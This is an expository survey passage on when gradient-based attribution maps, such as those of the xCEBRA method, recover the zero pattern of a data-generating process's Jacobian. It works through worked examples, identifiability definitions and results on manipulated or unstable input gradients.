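# Identifiability guarantees for gradient-based attribution maps

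## Attribution maps, Jacobians and data-generating processes

An attribution map is a table of scores for how strongly each input is tied to an output, or to a hidden factor behind the data. Machine-learning researchers compute such maps mostly to explain trained neural networks, for example, to show which pixels of a photograph counted towards the label "dog", or which entries on a form counted against a loan. Scientists sometimes use them to study the source of the data rather than the network. A neuroscientist might train a network on brain recordings to find out which neurons respond to an animal's position and which to its speed.

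That second use needs a justification that the first does not, because a network can perform well without resembling the process that produced its data. *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz et al., 2025) proposes xCEBRA, a method with a mathematical guarantee about that process. According to the paper, earlier gradient-based attribution methods lacked such guarantees.

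### Derivatives and the Jacobian

The simplest score for the tie between an input and an output is a partial derivative: the rate at which the output changes when one input changes a little and the others stay fixed. Take the function x₁x₂, the running example of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and its derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁. At the input (1, 1) both equal 1. Now add a second output, 3x₁, whose derivatives are 3 and 0 whatever the input. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these first derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. At (1, 1) it is:

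| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| output x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| output 3x₁ | 3 | 0 |

This is already an attribution map. The corner entry is 0 because the second output does not depend on x₂. But an entry can also be zero at a particular input even when the output does depend on that variable. At (0, 5), for example, the top row becomes (5, 0), because x₁ is 0 there and changing x₂ leaves the product at 0. The same entry is nonzero almost everywhere else. So the zero pattern of a Jacobian (which entries are zero, regardless of the size of the others) shows which outputs depend on which inputs only if one checks it across the whole data support, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce.

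### The standard attribution methods

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used derivatives of this kind to draw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter for a given class. Schneider and colleagues took their comparison methods from the software library Captum. Its documentation, *Algorithm Descriptions*, calls the derivative of a single network unit's output with respect to each input the **neuron gradient**. The "neuron" is an artificial one, even when the inputs are recordings of biological neurons. If the unit's output is x₁x₂, the scores at (1, 1) are (1, 1).

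*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced **Integrated Gradients**, which requires a baseline, an input that represents the absence of signal. The method averages the derivative with respect to each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. For the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of (½, ½), because both derivatives rise linearly from 0 to 1 along the line. A baseline of (1, 0) gives (0, 1), because only x₂ changes. Sarpong and Commey consider both results valid, each relative to its own baseline.

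**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. Since a network cannot run with inputs missing, the user must also choose what replaces them. Common choices are zero or the input's value from another sample, which is called shuffling. If the product x₁x₂ equals 1 and missing inputs are set to zero, the first input added changes the output by 0 and the second by 1, so each gets ½. The number of orders grows so fast with the number of inputs that software usually uses a random sample of orders.

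**Feature ablation** is a cruder method that replaces one input with a baseline value such as 0 and records the change in the output. For the product, setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores are (1, 1). They add up to 2, although the output is only 1 above its baseline.

The standard methods disagree even on a two-input multiplication, although none of them has made an arithmetic error. They also disagree at scale. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Every method in the family depends on a prior choice, such as a baseline, a path or a rule for absent inputs, and Sarpong and Commey want authors to report that choice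 alongside the map.

All of these procedures vary the inputs of a trained function by a rule that hardly depends on how those inputs were generated. Shuffling uses values from real samples, but it breaks the relations between those values.

### Explaining a model and explaining the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) introduced the names still used for the two uses of attribution. It starts from a dispute over how to fill in absent inputs when computing Shapley values. The interventional version draws values for an absent input without regard to the inputs that are present, while the observational version draws values that are likely given those inputs. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent and can differ when the inputs are correlated.

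Interventional and observational Shapley values can disagree about a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues used health survey data to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional value for body mass index was necessarily zero, because the model never used it. The observational value was not zero, because body mass index correlates with inputs that the model did use. Whether that is an error depends on the question the attribution is meant to answer.

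Chen and colleagues argued this with two further cases. In the first, a bank rejects a loan applicant, who wants to know what to change. The explanation should describe the bank's model, whether or not the model is good. They trained a logistic regression on data from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and changed as many as ten of them, one by one, to the average. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. An applicant who followed the observational ranking would work on changing features that the model does not use.

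The second case is the search for genes that determine how a leukaemia responds to a drug. The particular model is not of interest here, since many models may fit the data equally well. Chen and colleagues took real expression measurements for 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. Interventional values also recovered more of them from an Elastic Net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, than from the Lasso.

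The experiments support their advice to choose between the two kinds of Shapley value according to the application. They are weaker evidence that the attributions are true to the data. A ranking that finds more of the right genes than a rival ranking can help a laboratory decide what to test next, but it does not separate the genes that act from those that don't. Spreading credit over correlated genes also gives some credit to genes that do nothing. Entries that should be zero become nonzero, so the method is little help to someone who wants to know which entries of a map are really zero.

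The phrase has since taken on a broader meaning. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) estimate Shapley values for a model they cannot query, using only its inputs and predictions. They point out that different models can make identical predictions and still have different Shapley values, so no procedure could recover the model's own values from these data. They aim instead for attributions "true to the data", by which they mean an average over the simulated processes and models that their system was trained on. This average is a sensible best guess when nothing better is available, but it depends on the choice of simulations, and a low score does not show that a dependence is absent in the world.

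On a stricter reading, a map is true to the data if it matches the **data-generating process**, the mechanism in the world or in a simulation that produced the observations. This is the sense that matters for xCEBRA. Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish attribution from causal effects. They write that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, and that these associations become causal only under rarely stated assumptions about the data-generating process.

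### Latent factors, mixing function and encoder

Chen and colleagues ended by suggesting that the conflict between the two kinds of explanation would disappear if one could re-express a model in terms of independent factors underlying the data. xCEBRA also looks for underlying factors, but in a setting where the observed variables are effects, such as the measured neurons in a brain recording. In the leukaemia example, the observed variables are genes, which are causes of the drug response.

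Suppose a rat explores a box while electrodes record from its brain. Some of the cells are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a certain spot. Others are speed cells, whose firing rate follows how fast it runs, and head direction cells fire when the head points a particular way. Position, speed and heading are **latent factors**: quantities from which the observations arise but which the recording does not contain. (A camera may supply measurements of some of them.) Write z for the list of latent factors at one moment and x for the activity of all recorded neurons at that moment. The **mixing function** g turns the one into the other:

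x = g(z).

This is an idealisation, in which the same z always produces the same x. The experimenter has x, and knows neither z nor g.

The Jacobian of the mixing function, J_g, has one row per observed variable, here a neuron, and one column per latent dimension. The row of a pure speed cell has zeros in the two position columns and a nonzero entry in the speed column. A cell that responds to both position and speed has nonzero entries in all three. The zero pattern of J_g therefore shows which latents each neuron responds to, which is what the neuroscientist wanted to know, and it is defined without reference to any network. Schneider and colleagues illustrate their problem with a similar example, using the simulation package RatInABox, and they also seek a map that is not specific to a particular model.

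Because g cannot be accessed directly, we train a network, the **encoder** f, to map observations back to estimated factors. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022), which introduced xCEBRA's predecessor CEBRA, defines h = f∘g, which generates neural activity from the true factors and then encodes it. If the encoder were perfect, h would return the true factors exactly.

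| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| z | latent factors | d numbers |
| x | observed variables | D numbers |
| g | mixing function, x = g(z) | from d to D |
| f | encoder, from x to an estimate of z | from D to d |
| J_g | Jacobian of the mixing function | D rows, d columns |
| J_f | Jacobian of the encoder | d rows, D columns |
| J_f^+ | pseudo-inverse of J_f | D rows, d columns |

J_f has one row per latent dimension, and its entries are the neuron gradients. They measure how much the *estimate* of speed would change if one neuron's activity changed. The neuroscientist asked instead how much the neuron's activity changes when the speed changes. That is an entry of J_g, which has a different shape from J_f.

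By the chain rule, the Jacobian of h is the matrix product J_f J_g. For a perfect encoder this product is the identity matrix, which suggests inverting J_f to get J_g. However, ordinary inversion works only for square matrices, and J_f is usually not square because there are many more neurons than factors. The **pseudo-inverse**, or Moore–Penrose inverse, extends inversion to matrices of any shape.

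### The pseudo-inverse in a small case

Let a single latent factor z drive two neurons, with x₁ = 3z and x₂ = 4z. Then J_g is a column with entries 3 and 4. The encoder 0.12x₁ + 0.16x₂ returns z exactly, because 0.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 = 1. Its Jacobian J_f is the row (0.12, 0.16).

The pseudo-inverse of a single row is a column whose entries are the row's entries divided by the sum of their squares. Here the sum is 0.0144 + 0.0256 = 0.04, so the column's entries are 0.12/0.04 = 3 and 0.16/0.04 = 4, which are the entries of J_g.

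Other columns also give 1 when multiplied by (0.12, 0.16), such as the one with entries 25/3 and 0. Of these columns, the pseudo-inverse has the smallest sum of squares, 25 compared with roughly 69 for that alternative. This criterion comes from linear algebra, and nothing about rats or neurons requires the true J_g to satisfy it. The true J_g satisfies it in the example because the encoder weights the two neurons in the same 3 to 4 ratio in which the factor drives them. An encoder that used only the first neuron, x₁/3, would also recover z exactly. But the pseudo-inverse of its Jacobian has entries 3 and 0, so a reader of that map would wrongly conclude that the second neuron is unrelated to z.

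### The central question

Schneider and colleagues compute an attribution map from a trained encoder. Under assumptions about the data and the outcome of training, this map recovers which entries are zero in J_g, the Jacobian of the process that generated the data. It does not recover the numerical values of the other entries, because these depend on the units of the hidden variables. For example, measuring a hidden position in centimetres instead of metres divides a column of J_g by 100 but leaves the recordings and the zeros unchanged.

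## What it means for an attribution map to be identifiable

Suppose a researcher knows the distributions of height and weight in a population, but nobody has measured both on the same person. She cannot work out whether tall people are heavier, and more height measurements won't help. Basse and Bojinov (2020) use the general form of this problem as an example in *A general theory of identification*. They credit Koopmans, writing in 1949, with the term "identifiability" and with separating such problems from errors caused by small samples.

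The definition of identifiability has three parts: the set of possible worlds that the assumptions allow, what one would observe in each world, and a quantity of interest. The quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in any two worlds that produce the same observations. "Observations" here usually means the complete distribution of the data, as if the sample were infinite. The quantity need not describe the whole world, so one feature of a process can be identifiable even when the rest is not.

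The two worlds often agree only roughly, so the definition has to name the ambiguity that remains. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) calls a model identifiable *up to* a relation if that relation holds between any two versions of the model that give the same data distribution. For example, if a model is identifiable up to rescaling, two such versions can differ only by a scale factor.

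Assumptions help by excluding some of the possible worlds, which a preference among the remaining worlds does not do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that a prior or a regulariser, a training term that favours some solutions over others, may select a model without identifying it. xCEBRA's training includes such a term, the Jacobian penalty, which keeps the sum of squared entries of J_f small. xCEBRA's guarantee therefore needs an argument that the selected encoder leads to the right map.

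### Why the data do not fix the Jacobian

For attribution, a possible world consists of a mixing function g and a distribution of the latent factors z. The observations are the distribution of x = g(z), and the quantity of interest is J_g.

Changing a factor's unit, such as from metres to centimetres, rescales a column of J_g but does not change the recordings. In the earlier example, where one factor drives two neurons (x₁ = 3z and x₂ = 4z), describing the factor by z′ = 2z halves the entries from 3 and 4 to 1.5 and 2.

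A nonlinear change of coordinates can also alter how sensitivity varies with z. Suppose z varies between 1 and 2, and we describe it by its cube, z′ = z³. The chain rule divides each entry of the Jacobian by 3z², so the column is (1, 1.33) at z = 1 and (0.25, 0.33) at z = 2. An analyst using z would report that each neuron's sensitivity is constant over this range, while one using z′ would report that it falls by three quarters. Both describe the same data correctly, so even whether a neuron's response levels off depends on the choice of coordinates.

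Schneider and colleagues allow a measured quantity c to correspond to the latent factor z through an unknown one-to-one function, z = γ(c). The speed that drives an animal's neurons may therefore be a distorted version of the speed recorded on video, so the recording alone doesn't determine the latent factor.

With several factors there is also the possibility of mixing them. Let neuron 1 follow z₁ and neuron 2 follow z₂, where the two factors are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. Rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

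z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The new factors are again independent and standard normal, so their distribution does not reveal the rotation. But x₁ = (z₁′ − z₂′)/√2 and x₂ = (z₁′ + z₂′)/√2, so the Jacobian, which had two zeros before the rotation, now has none.

In all these cases, the new Jacobian of the mixing function is J_g(z)T(z), where T(z) is the Jacobian of the old coordinates with respect to the new ones. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) uses this relation to compare an estimated Jacobian with the true one. When each factor is rescaled separately, T is diagonal and multiplies each column of J_g by a number, so entries that were zero stay zero. If factors are mixed, T combines columns, which can make those entries nonzero.

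*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) shows that, in a broad class of models, any two models with the same data distribution differ only by a change of latent coordinates. The result assumes that the mixing functions are one-to-one and all reach the same set of observations. The remaining ambiguity consists of the changes that satisfy the assumptions about both g and the distribution of z.

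Two classical methods that use the same linear equation show how much depends on those assumptions. Factor analysis assumes independent normal factors with variance 1. This rules out doubling a factor, which would change its variance, but permits every rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes independent, non-normal factors with unknown distributions. It permits rescaling and relabelling but excludes rotations that mix factors, so only ICA preserves the zero pattern.

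### Four weaker and stronger targets

The full Jacobian cannot be identified without fixed coordinates, so in practice we need to ask how much of it a task requires. Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest judging identifiability by the task. A task is identifiable if every model that fits equally well gives the same output for it. The table lists four possible targets, from most to least demanding.

| Target | What stays unknown | A question it can answer |
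|---|---|---|
| Exact values | Nothing | How much does this neuron's activity change per unit of speed? |
| Values up to scaling of each column | The scale of each latent dimension, which may differ from point to point | Which of two neurons is more sensitive to speed? |
| Zero pattern by entry | The size of every nonzero entry | Which neurons respond to east–west position? |
| Zero pattern by block | Also, which dimensions within a block matter | Which neurons respond to position at all? |

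The second row explains why the entries in the cube example changed from point to point while their ratio stayed at 3 to 4. A change in one factor's coordinate multiplies its whole column by the same number. We can therefore compare two neurons' sensitivity to the same factor at the same moment, but not one neuron's sensitivity to speed with its sensitivity to heading, or its sensitivity at two different speeds.

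The last two rows differ when a factor has more than one dimension. A rat's position in a box has two, which form a block. Suppose a neuron's activity rises as the rat moves east and doesn't change as it moves north, so its entries for position are (1, 0). Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes both entries 0.71 in size. The neuron responds to position in both coordinate systems, but it responds to the second position coordinate only after the turn. Under block-wise identifiability, as Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, variables may be entangled inside a block but not across blocks.

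The order of the columns is also unknown unless there is some way to label them, such as an auxiliary variable like measured position. Without a label, a method may find two factors but not determine which is which.

Entry-level patterns can be identifiable without auxiliary variables under strong enough assumptions about the pattern itself. *Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search* (Kim and Zhou, 2026) requires every factor to have at least one observed variable that no other factor affects. It links two observed variables in a graph if they share a factor. Suppose neuron 1 responds to speed, neuron 3 to heading, and neuron 2 to both. The graph then links 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, but not 1 with 3. Its largest fully linked groups are {1, 2}, the neurons driven by speed, and {2, 3}, the neurons driven by heading. In practice the links must be inferred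 from measured statistical dependence, so the method also needs pairs that share a factor to be more strongly dependent than pairs that don't.

This is consistent with the rotation example, where two different zero patterns fitted the same data, because the condition excludes one of them. In the rotated version, both factors affect both neurons, so neither factor has a neuron of its own. If the rotated version were the true one, the method would return the wrong pattern, and we could not detect the error from the data.

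*DSReg* (2026) defines a factor's "footprint" as the set of observed variables it affects. If two factors have the same footprint, the pattern of nonzero entries alone cannot separate them, because a rotation of just those two factors leaves the pattern unchanged. Under a further assumption, the footprint of a mixture of factors with different footprints is the union of theirs. Mixing such factors therefore makes the map denser, which is why several of these methods search for the coordinates in which the map has the fewest nonzero entries.

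### The definitions of Schneider and colleagues

Schneider and colleagues first define the data-generating process and divide z into blocks z₁, …, z_G. They then define an identifiable map in three steps.

Definition 2, subspace identifiability, is about the encoder. Suppose f and f′ are two encoders that fit the data equally well, and write f_i for the part of the output that estimates block i. In the notation used here, the definition requires

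f_i(x) = L_i f′_i(x) for every block i,

where L_i is an invertible matrix. In words, the two encoders may stretch, rotate or skew each block differently, but they may not mix one block into another. The comparison is between functions and not between network weights. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, explain why: deep networks have more parameters than they need, so their weights are typically not identifiable, but for a large family of models the learned function is, up to a linear map. In the proof of their main theorem, Schneider and colleagues use the property relative to the true factors, f_i(g(z)) = L_i z_i.

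Definition 3, identifiable connectivity, is about the attribution maps. If A and A′ are the maps computed from two such encoders, their zeros must be in the same places:

A_ij = 0 if and only if A′_ij = 0.

The nonzero entries can take any values. "Connectivity" here means which observed variables are tied to which latent dimensions.

Definition 4, the ground-truth map, brings in the process itself. The map's zeros must be those of J_g:

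A_ij = 0 if and only if ∂g_i(z)/∂z_j = 0, at every z.

Schneider and colleagues aim to guarantee that the estimate equals J_g with each entry multiplied by some scale factor, which leaves what they call the "real zeros" in place.

Definition 2 fully fits that aim only when each block has one dimension, because L_i is then just a scale factor and leaves zeros at zero. In the position example, L_i can also be a rotation of the axes, which can turn the entries (1, 0) into two nonzero ones. For blocks with several dimensions, the target compatible with Definition 2 is therefore the pattern of which blocks are zero, not which individual entries are.

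### Three hard cases

The cases in this part are simple checks on whether the definitions pick out the maps one would want. They do not come from Schneider and colleagues.

A method that ignores the data and always returns a map of ones satisfies Definition 3, because any two encoders get the same map. But the map is useless, because it shows every neuron responding to everything. Definition 4 is therefore needed to ensure that the map is correct. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, where they looked for distances between latent points that stay the same when the coordinates change. A distance that equals 1 for any two different points always stays the same, but, as they note, it "reveals little about latent similarities". They therefore asked for a "meaningful" distance, and measured the length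 of the shortest path between the corresponding observations along the surface that the data occupy.

In Basse and Bojinov's terms, the difficulty arises because Definition 3 concerns the output of a method, while statisticians usually ask whether a feature of the process is identifiable. If the quantity of interest is the zero pattern of J_g, it is identifiable when the data and assumptions determine it, and a method can then recover it correctly or incorrectly.

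The second case is a problem for Definition 4. Let one factor drive two neurons, x₁ = z² and x₂ = z, with z between −1 and 1. The derivatives are 2z and 1. The first is zero only at z = 0, so no single entry A₁₁ can match it at every z. The first neuron depends on the factor, yet the definition provides no ground-truth map for this process.

Such points are common in brain recordings. If a head direction cell has a smooth tuning curve, the derivative is zero at its preferred direction, where firing peaks. A place cell that is silent outside its field has a zero derivative over most of the box. Read literally, Definition 4 excludes both kinds of cell, although the method is meant to help with them.

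An earlier workshop paper by the same group, Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues' *Identifiable attribution maps using regularized contrastive learning*, fixes this by setting an entry to 1 if the derivative is nonzero for *some* z, and to 0 otherwise. Under this definition, the squared neuron correctly gets a 1. Kim and Zhou and Zheng and colleagues define the pattern in the same way.

The third case concerns the word "throughout". A cell might start to respond only when the rat runs faster than it ever ran in the experiment. In the data, its activity would be the same as that of a cell with no link to speed. The two cells' responses differ only outside the data support, so no method can tell them apart without assumptions about how g continues beyond it. A zero in an identifiable map therefore means no dependence within the range of conditions that the data can contain.

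### Properties that are easily confused with identifiability

A map is faithful to a model if it correctly shows what that model computes. A faithful map of the earlier encoder x₁/3 gives neuron 2 a score of zero, which correctly describes the encoder but not the process. Faithfulness can also be hard to measure. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that ablation-based faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant choices in how researchers compute them.

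"Identifiability" has a second use in this area. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether a given trained network has a unique explanation under fixed standards of validity. Its experiments on small networks found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations for any one circuit. This ambiguity concerns a network whose weights are all known, whereas the ambiguity in J_g concerns a process that cannot be inspected.

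A map is robust if a small change in the input changes the map only a little. The map of ones is perfectly robust, but the true Jacobian may not be, for instance at the edge of a place field, where a cell goes from silent to active over a short distance.

Agreement across training runs is closer to identifiability, and disagreement can be a sign that it is missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. Syrota and colleagues trained a latent variable model twice on the same gene-expression data and found similar clusters of cells but very different distances between the clusters. Disagreement does not prove non-identifiability, though. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists variation across random seeds under estimation error, and treats non-identifiability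 as a separate failure, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More data should reduce estimation error but cannot remove non-identifiability. Agreement proves even less, since every run may be biased toward the same wrong solution. For example, if training always favoured encoders that use few neurons, each run might return x₁/3, and each map would omit neuron 2.

Finally, some attribution methods satisfy axioms, such as completeness for Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the encoder's output at the input and its output at the baseline. When z = 1, the neurons' activities are 3 and 4. With a baseline of zero, the scores are 0.36 and 0.64 for the encoder 0.12x₁ + 0.16x₂, and 1 and 0 for the encoder x₁/3. Both pairs add up to 1, so both satisfy completeness, but only the first links neuron 2 to the factor.

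## Why data do not fix a network's input gradients

A derivative at a data point depends on the function's values at nearby inputs, some of which may never occur in the data. So two networks can give the same output for every observation and still have different **input gradients** (also called neuron gradients).

If one factor z drives two neurons equally, then g(z) = (z, z) and every recording lies on the line x₁ = x₂. On this line, the encoders x₁ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ both return z, since 6z − 5z = z. They therefore agree on all data from this process, however much is collected, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (6, −5). J_g is a column with entries 1 and 1, so both neurons rise with z. A reader would wrongly conclude from the first gradient that neuron 2 is unrelated to z, and from the second that it falls as z rises.

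Infinitely many such encoders exist, because for any number a, the function ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ returns z on the line and has gradient (a, 1 − a). The two entries always add up to 1, because a step along the line raises both neurons by the same amount and must raise the output by that amount too. The data therefore fix the derivative along the line but not across it.

These encoders recover the factor perfectly, so they satisfy the subspace identifiability of Schneider and colleagues (Definition 2). But their gradients have zeros in different places, which violates identifiable connectivity (Definition 3). Taking the pseudo-inverse does not fix this by itself, as the earlier encoder x₁/3 showed.

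### The theorem for curved surfaces

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues proved a general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). They assume that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, or manifold, in a D-dimensional input space, where d is much smaller than D. At each data point, the **tangent space** consists of the d directions in which a tiny step stays on the surface. The other D − d directions are orthogonal to it and lead off the surface.

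Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target map, there is a second classifier with the same output at every point of the data surface, whose gradient differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. If the first d coordinates run along the surface, the second classifier must keep the original derivatives in those d directions, but it can match the target exactly in the other D − d. They rescale all scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each of the d fixed entries adds at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, and dividing by D gives the bound. For a 10-dimensional surface of images with 1,024 pixels, the bound is about 0.01.

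The thin-surface assumption is needed to copy a whole target map, but gradients are ambiguous whenever d is smaller than D, as the two neurons show. Linear algebra gives a more useful condition for the zero pattern. The data fix an entry of the gradient only if the corresponding input can vary alone without leaving the surface. Otherwise, among the networks that agree on all the data, some have a zero in that entry and others do not.

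Anders and colleagues' loan example shows both cases. A bank scores applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. It then adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equal 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, so the two financial inputs have much larger entries in the map than gender. The entry for gender is still 0.9 because applicants with the same income and taxes can differ in gender. The entry for income can change because income can't vary independently of taxes. If the bank instead adds −0.25 times the expression, the weights are 0.9, 0 and 0.25, and the entry for income is exactly zero although income still affects every decision through taxes.

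The theorem concerns smooth functions in general and does not guarantee that training a network can find such a function. Anders and colleagues therefore tested this on standard datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). They trained an ordinary classifier, then trained a second one to match its outputs while producing a gradient map in the shape of the number 42. The new maps had a similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical images, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The manipulation also held on test images, and a single manipulated network produced misleading maps for plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. This result is slightly weaker than the theorem because the outputs matched only approximately, but a user who checked accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

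As a remedy, Anders and colleagues project each gradient onto the tangent space, which removes the part that the data do not determine. In the two-neuron example, (1, 0) and (6, −5) both become (½, ½). The original and manipulated image classifiers also had similar maps after projection. But projection requires estimating the tangent space. For the digits and clothing, they fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. The photographs were too sparse for that, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. Training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Projection makes the map the same for all networks that agree on the data, but it does not guarantee that the map's zeros are those of J_g.

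Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) obtained a related result by changing the input rather than the network. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, they altered a photograph of a dog almost invisibly, so that the network's output stayed about the same but its attribution map resembled that of a cat. They traced this to the strong curvature of the network's function and reduced the effect by smoothing. This is a failure of robustness rather than identifiability, because the network and its gradient at each input are known. Smoothing would not help with x₁ and 6x₁ − 5x₂, which have no curvature.

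### What ordinary training does off the surface

Anders and colleagues set out to deceive, but training without that intent can leave the derivatives off the surface to chance. Suppose we fit a linear encoder w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to the two-neuron data by gradient descent. Each update adds a multiple of a data point to the weights. Every data point has two equal entries, so training changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. Weights that start at (0.5, −0.5) end at (1, 0), those that start at (5.5, −5.5) end at (6, −5), and those that start at (0, 0) end at (½, ½).

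Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed the same effect in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights they trained on data from a flat surface. Training leaves the components of these weights that point off the surface at their random starting values. With high probability, the part of the gradient that points off the surface has a length of at least √(kℓ/2mD), where k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the D input directions lead off the surface. This bound does not depend on the length of training or the amount of data. It is about 0.35 when half the hidden units are active and half the input directions lead off the surface.

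Smaller starting weights shrink the off-surface gradient in proportion, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks it a little at every training step. xCEBRA's Jacobian penalty acts on the gradient directly, and in the two-neuron example it would favour (½, ½), which has the smallest sum of squares. The proofs of Melamed and colleagues cover only flat surfaces and this simple network. In experiments with a three-layer network on simplified digits, smaller starting weights made the network harder to fool with input changes off the surface but had almost no effect on how easily changes along the surface fooled it.

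### When the data fill the input space

Under the idealised model x = g(z), the data lie on a thin surface whenever there are more neurons than latent dimensions. But real neurons are noisy, so real recordings do not lie exactly on this surface. If each neuron has its own noise, the recordings can spread in every direction and fill a full-dimensional region. Two differentiable functions that agree throughout such a region also have the same derivatives there, so the gradient is then identifiable in the limit of infinite data.

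In practice, the data can constrain the gradient only weakly. If z has a variance of 1 and each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the encoder 6x₁ − 5x₂ amplifies the noise and has a mean squared error of 0.0061. The error is 0.0001 for x₁ and 0.00005 for the average of the two neurons, whose gradient is (½, ½). The average is the most accurate of the three, but x₁, whose gradient is falsely zero for the second neuron, is worse by only 0.00005, or one part in 20,000 of the variance of z. A researcher who compared these two encoders by their predictions would probably call them equally good.

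More generally, a small error in a function's values puts no limit on the error in its slope. Adding sin(n²x)/n to any function of x changes its values by at most 1/n, but it changes the slope by n cos(n²x), which can be as large as n. With n = 100, predictions change by at most 0.01, while the slope changes by up to 100. As n grows, the predictions converge to the original function, but the largest slope error grows without bound. If the original function does not depend on x, its derivative is zero everywhere, while the altered function's derivative is nonzero at almost every point.

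We can exclude such additions by assuming that the function is smooth. The second derivative of sin(n²x)/n reaches n³, for example, so a cap on second derivatives rules it out for large n. Slopes are still harder to estimate than values. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, considered functions of D inputs that can be differentiated p times, and showed that under regularity conditions the best possible estimate of an m-th derivative from N samples has an error that shrinks like 1/N^r, with

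r = (p − m)/(2p + D).

In the formula, m is 0 for values and 1 for slopes. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the error when p = 2, calculated from the formula.

| Number of inputs | To halve the error in values | To halve the error in slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 10 | 128 times as much | about 16,000 times as much |

These figures already allow for the objection. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, an earlier paper by Stone, derives the same exponent for data whose density is bounded away from zero over the region of interest, so there are no empty directions.

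The gap depends heavily on the assumed smoothness. *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments* (2025) gives typical rates of 1/N^(2/(4 + D)) for values and 1/N^(2/(6 + D)) for a derivative. The second is Stone's formula with p = 3. With ten inputs, halving the error in the slopes then takes 256 times as much data, rather than the roughly 16,000 times needed when p = 2. Researchers studying a brain recording can rarely tell whether the function behind it has two derivatives or three. These rates also describe only how fast the error shrinks, so they don't guarantee an exact zero in a map, which requires the error to vanish.

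Classifiers have a further problem because users often compare only their labels, and matching labels don't fix the gradients even when the data fill the whole input space. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) showed in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can assign the same label to every possible input and have unrelated gradients except in an arbitrarily narrow zone around the decision boundary. For a classifier that answers yes when its score is positive, one can start with any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function that has the desired gradients. One can then add a constant large enough to make the function positive in each region where the answer is yes, and subtract a constant large enough to make it negative where the answer is no. These constants don't change the gradients, so the function needs further changes only near the boundary,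 to connect its positive and negative values.

Black and colleagues also found large differences between networks that nobody had manipulated. They retrained models on a German credit dataset, changing only the random seed or a single training example. On average, models of similar accuracy shared fewer than two of their five most important features.

### Whether training aligns gradients with the data

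The best reply to this argument is that training may favour networks whose gradients lie along the data surface. If a gradient lay entirely in that surface's tangent space, the network's values on the data would determine it.

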